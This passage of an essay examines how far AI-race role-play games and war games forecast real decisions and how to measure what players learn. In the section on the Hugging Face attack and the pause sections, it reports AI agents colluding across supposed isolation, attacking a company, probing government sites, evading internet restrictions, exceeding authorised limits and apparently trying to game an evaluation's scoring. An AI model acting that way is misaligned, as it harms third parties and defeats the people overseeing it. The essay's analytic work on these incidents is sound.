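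Such a comparison could start with the inspection experiment. Researchers would run both versions with models and publish the predicted difference before any human group played. If the models predicted this and several other differences correctly, researchers would have some reason to trust them on similar rule changes that they couldn't afford to test with people. If the models predicted no effect and the human groups showed a large one, running the models thousands more times wouldn't correct the error.

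## How game results compare with real decisions

Researchers can test whether role-play resembles real decisions by disguising a real dispute, having people act it out, and comparing the players' decision with what happened. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then at Victoria University of Wellington, did this with disputes ranging from a nurses' strike to a threatened war between Iraq and Syria. His results are good evidence that role-play can forecast some decisions, though the disputes were much simpler than a race to build advanced AI.

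### Students, game theorists and a dam on the Euphrates

In the study reported in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), each player read about one role and then about the dispute, joined a group with one player for every role, and negotiated, usually for an hour or less. The players then chose whichever of three to six listed options was closest to their group's decision. Other students read about the same dispute and picked the outcome they thought most likely, without role-playing. Green also asked game theorists to use their expertise to choose from the same list.

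*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes to those in the earlier study and dropped one, in which a drug company's directors made a decision without meeting the consumers it affected. The dropped dispute was the only one where game theorists had forecast more accurately than role-players. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision in the remaining eight disputes.

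| Dispute | Picking at random | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' demand for state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steelmaker's investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
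| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play was right about twice as often as either alternative, which most people would not have guessed. When Green asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how often they expected each group to be right, the median answers were 50 per cent for the game theorists and 40 per cent for the role-players.

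The water dispute is the closest to the crises in AI games. By 1975 Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow to Iraq. Both countries were massing troops on the border when Saudi Arabia called them to talks. Iraq could declare war or bomb the dam, or Syria could release more water. Syria released more, as it did in nine of the ten role-plays. But this was one of the easier cases, since half of the students and three quarters of the game theorists also predicted the outcome. It is also the only one of the eight cases in which two states were close to war.

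Eight disputes is a small sample, but role-play beat the game theorists in every one. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 times. The choice of disputes is a bigger worry. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, warns that researchers who study past events may pick the ones that surprised experts, which makes expert judgement look worse than it is. The table gives some reason to suspect this, since the students' judgement was less accurate than picking at random in the first three disputes. However, role-play was also well ahead in the water dispute and the nurses' strike, where at least half of the students guessed correctly. Choosing surprising cases may therefore exaggerate role-play's advantage, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

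Role-players also spent longer on the problem. In the steelmaker's case, students using their judgement took 15 minutes on average, while some groups of role-players took an hour. Extra time is unlikely to fully explain the role-players' greater accuracy, because the game theorists who spent longer were no more accurate than the others. A better test would have had some groups discuss the dispute for an hour without taking roles.

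Other critics suggested that Green had chosen disputes unsuited to game theory. In response, he chose the three new disputes from types that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists' average accuracy rose to 39 per cent on these, still well below the role-players' 63 per cent. Green concedes there is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so he tested the people more than the theory. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists he first approached took part.

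According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of the debate, a critic, Bolton, objected that designers need game theory even to set up a role-play. The objection is partly reasonable, because someone has to decide which parties and options matter. In six of the eight disputes, the researchers wrote the list of options after the dispute had ended, when they knew which outcome it had to include. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replies that his critics' concerns do not threaten his conclusion that forecasters should prefer role-playing.

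The most favourable review is not independent. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the biases in Green's study favoured the game theorists. But Armstrong had written up four of the original six disputes and supplied much of their data. He also discloses that, with the editor's permission, he told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' objections. Still, he calls for someone with more faith in game theory to repeat the work.

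### From one decision to a whole race

Green's players had to get one decision right, whereas an AI game involves a series of them. If players have an independent 62 per cent chance of getting each of five decisions right, they get all five right only 9 per cent of the time. After the first mistake, they are also reacting to a situation the real decision-makers never face.

Armstrong expects role-play to help most when two parties are in conflict, because it is hard to represent many different interests faithfully. Washington and Lee University in Virginia held mock conventions from 1908 to choose a presidential candidate for the party out of office. By 1984 they had named the real candidate 13 times out of 18. But in the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the mock convention and the polls were each right eight times. *Intelligence Rising* also has more than two parties, with four teams,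 and the AI Futures exercise has up to 14 players.

Green's results also don't cover the consequences of decisions. They suggest that a student playing a negotiator may choose much as the real negotiator did, but they don't show that a facilitator's ruling on the damage from a cyberattack, or a dice roll for whether a new AI system is safe, is realistic. In most AI games, such rulings affect the ending as much as the players' choices do.

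The results for inexperienced players are more encouraging. In some of the steelmaker role-plays, Green gave the chairman's role to students who came forward as natural leaders and the financial roles to students good with numbers. Five of these eight groups reached the real decision, compared with five of the nine groups with random casting. Armstrong also cites a review of political role-playing that found similar results with experts and novices. The samples are small, but organisers with a fixed budget should probably run more games rather than recruit more distinguished players.

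Armstrong recommends about ten sessions for a forecast, split between two independently written descriptions of the situation. He also suggests asking some players to act as they would themselves in the role and others to act as they think the real person would. If the results differ, forecasters should be less confident in both. Organizers of AI games rarely do any of this, although varying the players' instructions requires no extra resources and would address Schelling's distinction between advising a government and imitating it.

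### Ignored warnings about Vietnam

Organisations can ignore an accurate forecast. When New Zealand broke up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at a rival company, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the new companies. Green reports that the executives disregarded the result because their behaviour in the role-play was so different from what they believed competitors would do. One of them later said the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". However, people have little reason to tell researchers about a role-play that turned out to be wrong, so accounts like this may make the method look more accurate than it is.

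The Pentagon's Sigma games on Vietnam raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Armstrong counts one Pentagon role-play, apparently from this series, as a successful prediction. In that game, senior officers found that limited bombing of North Vietnam would fail, unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and not bombing was better overall. President Johnson and his advisers chose limited bombing, which failed.

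The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I 64 Final Report* describes a game played in April 1964 by three teams of about 15 people from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies. Adjudicators used their own judgement to decide what happened. The game led to the conclusion that American air power would have little effect on the Viet Cong, who needed only 15 tons of supplies a day, or six truckloads of two and a half tons each. The supply figure is a better reason to doubt the bombing than the adjudicators' view that it would fail, because analysts could check the figure without replaying the game.

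Almost all the Sigma games ended in a communist victory or a stalemate that led to protests in America. According to the Hoover Institution, the administration already had "ominous conclusions" from several of them by early 1964. A later game ended too late to inform Johnson's announcement on 28 July 1965 that he was raising the number of American troops in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma II 65 Final Report* dates that game to 26–30 July.

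Officials could also reach the gloomy forecast without a game. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a press article, describes a State Department task force under Robert Johnson that examined the government's options before the escalation. Despite the headline, this seems to have been mostly a staff study. Walt Rostow, who ordered it, later became a leading supporter of greater American involvement. The war escalated anyway, which suggests that the administration did not ignore the Sigma games merely because they were games. A president may expect a war to go badly and still prefer it to a defeat for which voters would blame him immediately.

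Few people now mention the game in the *Sigma I 66 Final Report*, which senior officials played in September 1966. The game began with North Vietnam weakened by famine and willing to scale back the war, and it ended with 100,000 Viet Cong still in the South. A reader who studied only this game would have learned little about the next nine years, though its premise was not a forecast. Suppose a government runs 20 exercises that each identify five possible disasters, and one disaster in ten later happens. A historian looking for ignored warnings will find about ten of them and overlook the 90 disasters that never happened.

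### Crimson Contagion and the missing masks

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019, with federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals and local governments. In the scenario, travellers carried a new influenza virus from China around the world, and it was projected to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000. Covid-19 emerged a few months later. In March 2020, the New York Times described the exercise in *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*.

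The more valuable findings concerned the American government in 2019. Agencies were unsure who was in charge, states had trouble requesting supplies, and domestic manufacturers could not make enough protective equipment. These weaknesses existed whether or not a pandemic was coming, and officials could confirm them by reading the relevant laws and counting masks. The resemblance between the two outbreaks is the least useful part of the comparison, because experts had long expected a pandemic to start with a respiratory virus. Influenza also differs from Covid-19 in an important way, since manufacturers already knew how to make influenza vaccines and antiviral drugs.

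The New York Times reported the White House's defence that it had responded to the exercise with an order to improve influenza vaccines. The order addressed the virus in the scenario more than the organisational failures, which mattered whatever the virus. But the department circulated a draft of its findings only in October 2019, and no government could have rebuilt the supply of protective equipment by the following spring. A fair test of whether officials learn from exercises would include findings they had several years to act on.

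### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, AI companies and governments faced several situations that resembled those in the games. The closest match was the attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

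More than a year earlier, RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had featured an attack by AI agents that nobody controlled. In the exercise, as in reality, about a week passed before anyone identified the attackers. RAND's staff had written both the attack and the delay into the script, so the resemblance is not evidence of whether players behave realistically.

A match between a game's result and a real event is strong evidence that the game is accurate only if a less accurate game would probably not have produced the same result. Suppose rogue agents attack in 80 per cent of runs of an accurate game and 70 per cent of runs of an inaccurate one, because designers of both like dramatic plots. If a run includes such an attack and a real one then happens, someone who had thought the game equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate should raise their confidence in it only from 50 to 53 per cent.

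The differences are more instructive. RAND's players knew nothing of the agents' motives and planned for an enemy that was taking over factories. METR found that the real agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how an evaluation scored them. The company that ran the real agents also identified them, but the exercise had no team playing a developer that might find the answer in its own records. The real case gives some support to the RAND players' finding that the government would depend on private experts. A revised exercise could include a developer team that decides how soon to tell the government what it knows.

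### Companies that paused

No team in the recorded runs of *Intelligence Rising* delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. Real companies did pause some work in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

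In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and using its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

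These decisions don't contradict the game's result, because the game concerned a far more advanced system. A team that waits on the last turn may lose everything to a rival, but a company that postpones one model can release another later. OpenAI, for example, began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, on 3 September, between two of its pauses.

The length of the game's turns also makes the comparison difficult. Each turn lasts two years, so players can't choose to pause for two weeks, run more tests and see what their rivals do. Some of the apparent recklessness in the games may come from players having to choose between deploying and waiting a full turn.

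The real pauses look more like the ones that some *Intelligence Rising* teams agreed to before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree. The facilitators considered those perhaps less realistic than other events in the game. The pauses in the summer of 2026 are a reason to take them somewhat more seriously, although OpenAI and Anthropic paused for weeks and on their own, without a treaty. Designers could now compare players with companies fairly by giving teams an early system that misbehaves in tests and letting them delay its release for a few months. If players almost never delayed it, they would seem more reckless than the companies they represent.

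*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to do the same. A company can admit evaluators without fear of falling far behind, so these promises are little evidence of whether either company would slow down if the other might not. Still, evaluators could later supply the information that a more demanding agreement would need.

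### Agreements that ask for little

In *Intelligence Rising*, late talks between the American and Chinese blocs usually failed. Real governments and companies reached two agreements in late September 2026. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, the Associated Press reported.

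The teams in the game were trying to negotiate limits on powerful systems, but neither agreement requires anyone to hold one back. A company can sign the accord and keep racing. The two governments can exchange warnings about accidents while each tries to get ahead, and the Associated Press quoted Trump that same week as promising never to "stifle" AI. An agreement that requires little is easier to sign, so these two are only weak evidence that late bargaining would go better than the games suggest. Both were also reached before anyone had built the kind of system that dominates the games' final turns, at a stage when the facilitators thought players still had time to build trust.

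The incident channel resembles the back channel to Beijing that RAND's players wanted in Robot Insurgency. The resemblance doesn't show that the exercise influenced anyone, since diplomats have favoured such channels since the Cold War. The comparison will be more useful once there is an incident to report. A government might then stay silent because a report would reveal how advanced its systems are, and players can explore that kind of failure in a game beforehand.

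Researchers could also use the dialogue to test role-play on a decision about AI before the outcome is known. Axios reported that the next exchange is due by November. Researchers could publish a list of possible outcomes now, such as a shared definition of an incident, a joint test of the channel or no agreement. They could then run ten short sessions with two players for each government and compare the results with forecasts from specialists who had not role-played. One correct forecast would prove little, but researchers would learn more about how well role-play forecasts AI diplomacy from 20 such tests than from any number of resemblances found afterwards.

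### Stakes, institutions, politics and time

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for real decisions. Critics of AI games can point out that players lack several things, including real stakes. As in the laboratory experiments, players without real stakes could race more or less than real decision-makers would.

The absence of institutions in games has clearer effects. Two people playing a company can agree within a minute to cheat. In a real company, the plan would involve engineers, lawyers and managers, any of whom might object or tell a journalist. These people can also slow down good decisions, so a game is likely to exaggerate how quickly teams betray or rescue each other. Designers could give one player on each team the power to delay or leak an action, then count how many secret breaches still succeed.

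Domestic politics affects which agreements are possible. A player representing the United States can trade away an advantage because the deal is good for the world, but a president has to defend that deal to Congress and at the next election. Real negotiators can also take months to study a draft, consult experts and learn from small incidents, while players who have just met must often settle a treaty before the session ends. Hurried players may fail where diplomats would succeed, but they never have to keep an agreement going through ten years of changing governments.

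Many designers would answer that they never meant their games to forecast anything. Green quotes Schelling's view, from 1961, that no straightforward analysis will produce "a comprehensive map of the alternative routes, processes, and outcomes" in a conflict. A game can reveal a route that nobody had considered, and the route needs to appear only once for people to think about it. Even an outcome that most sessions avoid can be a useful warning. Armstrong describes a role-play of contract talks between a forecasting institute and its publisher, which in reality ended in cancellation. Most sessions ended in agreement, but the results implied a 42 per cent chance of cancellation, compared with 12 per cent from unaided judgement.

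This defence is sound, but it doesn't justify every use of a game. Players can imagine far more disasters than any government can prepare for, so officials need at least a rough idea of how likely each one is. How rough depends on what they intend to do. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 200, it is worthwhile when the danger is more than 0.5 per cent likely. A channel for reporting incidents may well be that cheap, so a plausible story from a game is almost enough to justify it. If sabotaging a rival's data centre would cost 100 to prevent the same loss, the danger has to be more than 50 per cent likely, and no AI game has yet provided evidence of that kind.

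## What players learn and how it is measured

A game may make officials better at preventing a disaster even if it can't be used to estimate how likely one is. Many organisers run games mainly for this reason, but they have published few measurements of what their players learn.

### Enjoyment, knowledge, belief, skill and action

People who praise a game may only mean that they enjoyed it. They may also have learned facts, such as that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Some come to believe something new, for example that any AI treaty would collapse. Others may have become better at negotiating lasting treaties, even in situations they had never seen, and some may later act differently at work. Evidence of one of these outcomes isn't evidence of the others, because a player can enjoy the game, learn no facts and leave believing something false.

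The makers of *Intelligence Rising* have promised several kinds of outcomes. One aim CSER lists for the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in governments and companies, which is a change in belief. According to the introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the game will enable players to "pre-empt problems", which takes skill and action. A survey could show that players now find the technology plausible, but this would not show that they can pre-empt problems.

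A change in belief is also harder to count as a success. If a player's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the game has helped only if 40 per cent is closer to the truth, which nobody knows. Researchers can partly address this by also asking players to forecast events that can soon be checked, such as whether the United States and China will use their new incident channel within a year. If players forecast such events better than similar people who haven't played, that is some reason to trust what else the game has taught them.

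CSER says it will publish the results of its player surveys "shortly". A preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues refers to a forthcoming evaluation by Mani and colleagues, but the evaluation doesn't seem to have appeared by October 2026. Until it does, the main evidence is the facilitators' impression that players' beliefs can change a great deal, and what individual players have written.

After enjoying *Intelligence Rising*, one player published a simpler version for 8 to 20 people, *AGI development role playing game*, which adds the AI alignment community as a team. But people who design a game after playing one were probably already interested in such games.

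### Tests and self-reports

*Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, by Palha, Bouwer and colleagues, evaluates *Age of Intelligence*, the Amsterdam megagame in which a cyberattack grounded all air traffic. Of the 30 participants, 28 filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Eleven said they had learned something about AI and ethics, ten a little, seven nothing and none a lot. Many, including one who "had a blast", still enjoyed the game.

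The questionnaire also listed ten abilities, such as describing an ethical issue related to privacy. Participants could agree that they had the ability after the game, disagree, or say that they already had this knowledge. On average, 44 per cent chose the last answer. Without that option, many of them would probably have agreed, and the game would have looked more educational than it was.

Only 21 per cent of respondents agreed that they could explain and justify ways to reduce the ethical risks of AI, while 46 per cent disagreed. This is surprising, since the rules required companies to explain to a referee how they would deal with such risks. One possible reason is that some respondents were referees or played governments, so they had less practice. Another is that busy referees accepted plans that did not convince the players who had made them up.

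Tests measure what players have learned better than self-reports do. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes a party game about how generative AI behaves, which 30 adults played in groups of three. They answered questions before and after the game, and the researchers graded each answer as accurate, flawed or showing no clear understanding. This grading can reveal when a player has gone from no clear understanding to a flawed one, which the player would report as learning.

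The same grading would work for an AI race game. Researchers could show players two payoff tables, one for a prisoner's dilemma and one for a stag hunt, and ask in which mutual restraint can last without enforcement. A player who didn't know the answer before the game and answers "neither" afterwards has learned a false lesson.

Measuring what players learn requires testing them both before and after the game. In *AgentBnB* (2025), four volunteers each played a cybersecurity exercise alone for about an hour, then answered a questionnaire that included multiple-choice questions on the subject. They had not answered these questions beforehand, so a correct answer might reflect what they already knew, and two of the four had taken introductory courses.

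Skill at reaching agreements is harder to test. *Agora* (2026) describes a game in which players practise reaching consensus on policy questions with AI personas based on people's recorded voices. Interviewers asked players whether they could see why someone might hold a very different opinion, and whether the game made consensus feel "achievable or artificial". Organisers of AI games could use these questions, but a player can feel confident about finding consensus and still be bad at it.

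A test of performance would give former players a new dispute and examine the deal they make. For example, pairs could receive the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma version of the earlier RAND example and try to write a treaty that neither side would want to break. If they agree that the winner will share its benefit, any transfer above about 0.67 is enough, so a grader can mark the treaty without judging how persuasively anyone spoke. Some disputes should include a rival that is certain to cheat undetected, so that the test can distinguish better negotiators from players who have learned to sign everything.

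### What World Climate taught its players

Researchers have studied *World Climate*, a role-play of climate negotiations, on a much larger scale. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed participants in 39 sessions in eight countries. The sessions involved 2,042 people, aged from 11 to over 75.

The players form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. They try to agree on emissions that keep global warming well below 2°C. After a short talk by the facilitator, they negotiate and make pledges, and a computer model immediately calculates the expected warming. In the organisers' experience, the first pledges always fall short and often lead to around 3.3°C. The facilitator explains why, the delegations negotiate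 once or twice more, and the session ends with a debrief.

After the game, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and reported a greater desire to learn and to act. Those whose sense of urgency rose more also tended to become more intent on acting, but gains in knowledge were not associated with gains in intention to act. Americans who opposed government regulation of free markets gained at least as much as those who supported it.

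Rooney-Varga and colleagues found no link between knowledge and intention, which is a useful warning to organisers who assume that informed players will act. However, participants reported their sense of urgency and their intentions in the same questionnaire, so enthusiasm at the end of the session could have raised both. The study also did not measure whether participants acted on their intentions.

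Evaluators of AI games need to ask players what they would now do, as well as how worried they are, because urgency can lead players to different actions. In *World Climate*, a player who feels more urgency will probably want to cut emissions, which helps everyone. A player who feels more urgency about AI may want to pause development, or to win the race before China does. In RAND's Cyber Surprise, urgency was a reason to attack. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that AI games should be more frightening.

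Players' knowledge is also easier to judge in *World Climate*, because its model closely reproduces climate data since 1850. A facilitator's ruling on what happens after AGI can't be checked against a comparable record, so testing whether players remember it may only measure how well they absorbed the facilitator's opinion.

### Why before-and-after surveys mislead

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 raised attendees' average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about six percentage points without using a game, so a similar rise among players during an afternoon game may not be due to the game itself.

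Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the arguments with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

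Most AI games also begin with a talk about the technology and its dangers. If an identical survey found the same rise after one of these games, the talk alone might have caused it.

Even for this event, the average is hard to interpret. Around 180 people attended, so about half are missing from the comparison. If their views didn't change on average, the rise across the whole audience was only 3.2 points. The two men who had just been on stage also ran the survey. They acknowledge that participants may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, although the survey was anonymous.

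The average change also varied widely with people's prior familiarity with the subject. Estimates rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, but fell by four points among the ten who called themselves experts, although only two of those ten changed their answer. People reported their prior familiarity only after the event, so those who had found it eye-opening may have underestimated how much they had known. If the pattern is real, however, organisers can't assume that a game that changes students' minds will also change the minds of experienced officials.

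Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among newcomers. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* believe their players become more aware of how uncertain the future of AI is. If they are right, a game and a talk could raise estimates of risk equally but move confidence in opposite directions, so evaluators should ask about both risk and confidence.

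Three minutes of explanation about AI risks may be enough to change the views people report. In a pilot study described in Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 participants saw brief explanations of these risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent reported more concern about catastrophic risks and 80 per cent reported more support for federal regulation. It isn't clear how long such changes last, but anyone who proposes a four-hour game to raise concern should compare it with these short explanations.

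A control group helps show which changes are due to the role-play. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants played a language model in training, while a control group received different material. The final sample had 274 people. The role-players reported greater AI literacy than the control group, which is good evidence that the role-play had an effect. Trust in AI fell in both groups, perhaps because both had read about the limitations of AI. Had researchers surveyed only the role-players, they could easily have concluded that the role-play caused the drop in trust.

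*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested whether interactive simulations help people think critically about AI. Participants identified problems with AI and proposed solutions, both before and after an activity. On fairness, average scores rose from 0.47 to 0.77 with the interactive simulation, a gain of 0.30, but the two control groups improved about as much, by 0.36 and 0.29. Participants may have learned from all three activities, or just from trying the same kind of question twice.

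### How large a trial would have to be

In a proper trial, researchers would randomly assign people to play the game or do something else, and compare the two groups. The best comparison is a talk and discussion of the same length that covers the same facts, because an organiser could offer that instead. If the control group does nothing, the trial can show that the workshop as a whole works, but not that the game is worth the extra effort.

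Employers may not want to send staff to the control group. A waiting list solves this, since everyone eventually gets to play. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) describes such a trial in the British civil service, which tested a course that trained analysts to teach others about evaluation methods. The task force randomly assigned individuals to the course or a waiting list, and compared their confidence in giving such training and the size of their professional networks. A trial of an AI game could have officials on the waiting list attend the talk first and play later.

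The trial also has to be large enough. Suppose the researchers want to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.) An effect of this size would lift an average player to about the 62nd percentile of the control group, which is modest but worth having. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect if it exists, the number of people in each arm of the trial is

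*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175.

The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

This calculation assumes that each person's score is independent of everyone else's, which is wrong for people who play together. If one group's treaty collapses in nuclear war, all of its members may leave gloomy. The intra-group correlation measures this dependence, and a value of 0.1 means that a tenth of the variation in scores is between groups. With *m* people in each group, researchers have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.1. For groups of ten, the multiplier is 1.9, so each arm needs about 333 people, or about 33 games.

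| Players in each game | Multiplier | People per arm | Games per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 228 | 57 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 333 | 33 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 683 | 23 |

Megagames need the fewest sessions but the most people. Small games are the better choice if officials are harder to recruit than facilitators, which will usually be the case.

A trial with 33 games and 33 talks would be a lot for one small team, since the 43 recorded runs of *Intelligence Rising* took almost four years. But RAND had completed 52 runs of its crisis exercises by October 2025, and several organisers could share a trial if they agreed on the questions.

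An effect of 0.3 may also be too much to expect when the control group hears a good talk, because the talk will probably change some minds too. If the game's effect is only 0.15 larger than the talk's, each arm needs four times as many people, about 1,330, or 133 games.

Before-and-after surveys are very useful as part of a trial, but they don't replace one. If players' scores before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score removes about half of the variation, and roughly 17 games per arm would be enough. Dropout increases the number of games needed. If only seven in ten players answer a survey six months later, researchers need about 40 games per arm to detect an effect of 0.3 at that point without the adjustment.

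That later survey is worth the expense because it can show whether any effects lasted and whether anyone acted on what they learned. Researchers should decide in advance which actions count, such as proposing inspection terms for an agreement or setting up a contact for AI incidents, and check them against documents where they can. If 20 per cent of the control group and 30 per cent of the players took such a step, detecting the difference would require about 290 people in each arm if they were independent, or about 550 if they were in groups of ten with the same intra-group correlation.

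### A debrief that looks for the cause

When a treaty collapses in a game, the other players tend to blame whoever broke it, which teaches them little about the next treaty. In a better debrief, players work out which rule, belief or missing guarantee caused the failure. These causes roughly match the temptation, fear and unreliable promises described at the start.

The facilitator could proceed as follows:

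1. Before anyone reveals a secret, each player writes down what their team did, why, and how likely they thought each other team was to keep the treaty.
2. The facilitator reveals the secret moves, and the teams compare their estimates with what happened.
3. Teams that broke the treaty answer the questions below.
4. The players choose one change and replay the last turn or two.

| Question | What a "yes" suggests | A change to try |
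|---|---|---|
| Would you have broken the treaty even if you had been certain that everyone else would keep it? | The rules made cheating pay | Share the winner's gains or penalise breaches |
| Would you have kept it if the game had had two more turns? | The rules removed the threat of retaliation | Hide which turn is the last |
| Did you expect a rival to cheat when it meant to comply? | The team had a false belief | Let rivals inspect each other before they choose |
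| Did you trust the rival's leaders but not their successors? | A guarantee was missing | Give inspectors a mandate that outlasts an election |

The written estimates have to come first because people who have just seen a catastrophe may not remember, or admit, what they expected. They also help interpret the answers. In the simple stag hunt from earlier, holding back made sense only above 50 per cent. A team that wrote down 40 per cent and broke the treaty therefore acted sensibly on its belief, and the group should discuss how the rival could have reassured it. If the team wrote down 70 per cent, fear doesn't explain the breach. The team may have wanted a prize that the designer hadn't intended, or misunderstood a rule, like the Alphabet player who didn't know how secret actions worked.

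Players may still give flattering reasons for their choices. The replay is a partial check. If a team says it broke the treaty because it knew which turn was last, it should keep the treaty when the facilitator hides that information. But one replay can go well by luck, and players who have just seen a disaster may be more careful under any rules.

Surveying players before and after a debrief can measure what the debrief adds. In *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (2026), 16 teenage girls at a summer workshop played a game about bias in AI. They rated their agreement with the statement "Bias in AI is not harmful" before and after the game, and then held a group discussion, so any change in their ratings came before the discussion. A third questionnaire after the discussion could have measured its effect as well.

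Organisers of AI games could randomly assign some groups to discuss the questions above and others to have an ordinary conversation of the same length. They could also debrief half the groups immediately and half the next morning, to test Bloomfield's advice from the 1950s to give players time to come out of their roles. Either comparison would be much cheaper than a trial of the whole game because the organisers are already running the sessions.

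### Do race games teach people to race?

An Axios article on *Intelligence Rising* reports a worry that thinking of AI development as a race pushes developers towards dangerous choices. A game about an AI race could do the same to its players. They spend four hours competing, see cooperation fail, and may conclude that it always fails.

In a stag hunt, such a conclusion can bring about the failure it predicts. Suppose an official thinks the other country is 60 per cent likely to hold back. With the earlier payoffs, the official's own country should hold back too. If a discouraging game lowers the estimate to 45 per cent, racing becomes the better choice, although the official still prefers mutual restraint and the other country hasn't changed. A survey about the danger of AI would not detect this shift, and evaluators using it might even count the game as a success because the official is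 now more worried. Evaluators should therefore ask players how likely they think each government is to keep a treaty.

The design of *Intelligence Rising* gives some grounds for the worry, because its slides list no victory for teams that agree not to build transformative AI. *World Climate* instead gives all the delegations one shared goal. Similarly, players of the board game *Daybreak* act as governments working together on climate change. *Daybreak* inspired the designer of a board game about competition between AI companies, which is described in AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance (2024 April)* (2024). The designer worries that companies in a race struggle to find time, money and computing power to control their systems and protect them from theft.

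Removing the race from the game would not be a good solution, because real companies and governments compete, and a game in which everyone wants to cooperate would leave players unprepared for a rival that cheats. If the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma, players are right to be pessimistic about unenforced treaties, and a game that made them less so would do harm. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* can point to runs that ended well, but most players see only one run.

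Replaying the game under changed rules addresses this problem. A group whose treaty has just failed could go back two turns and play again with working inspections, or with an agreement to share the gains. This would take about an hour, at half an hour per turn. If the treaty now holds, the players have seen that racing can happen and that it depends on conditions people might change. If it fails again, they have learned that this remedy isn't enough on its own.

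*World Climate* gives this approach some support. Its players always fail at first, learn why and try again, and they leave with more hope and more urgency, so early failure doesn't have to make people fatalistic. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a country that cuts its emissions makes the climate safer even if no others do, while a country that stops developing AI may leave the danger almost unchanged if the others continue.

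A replay can mislead players too. If the facilitator announces that inspectors now catch every breach, the treaty will probably hold, but the players won't have learned whether real inspectors could do that. The facilitator should say which assumption changed and what would make it true. For an inspection regime, this might mean finding a way to count the chips in a foreign data centre, which engineers could work on after the game.

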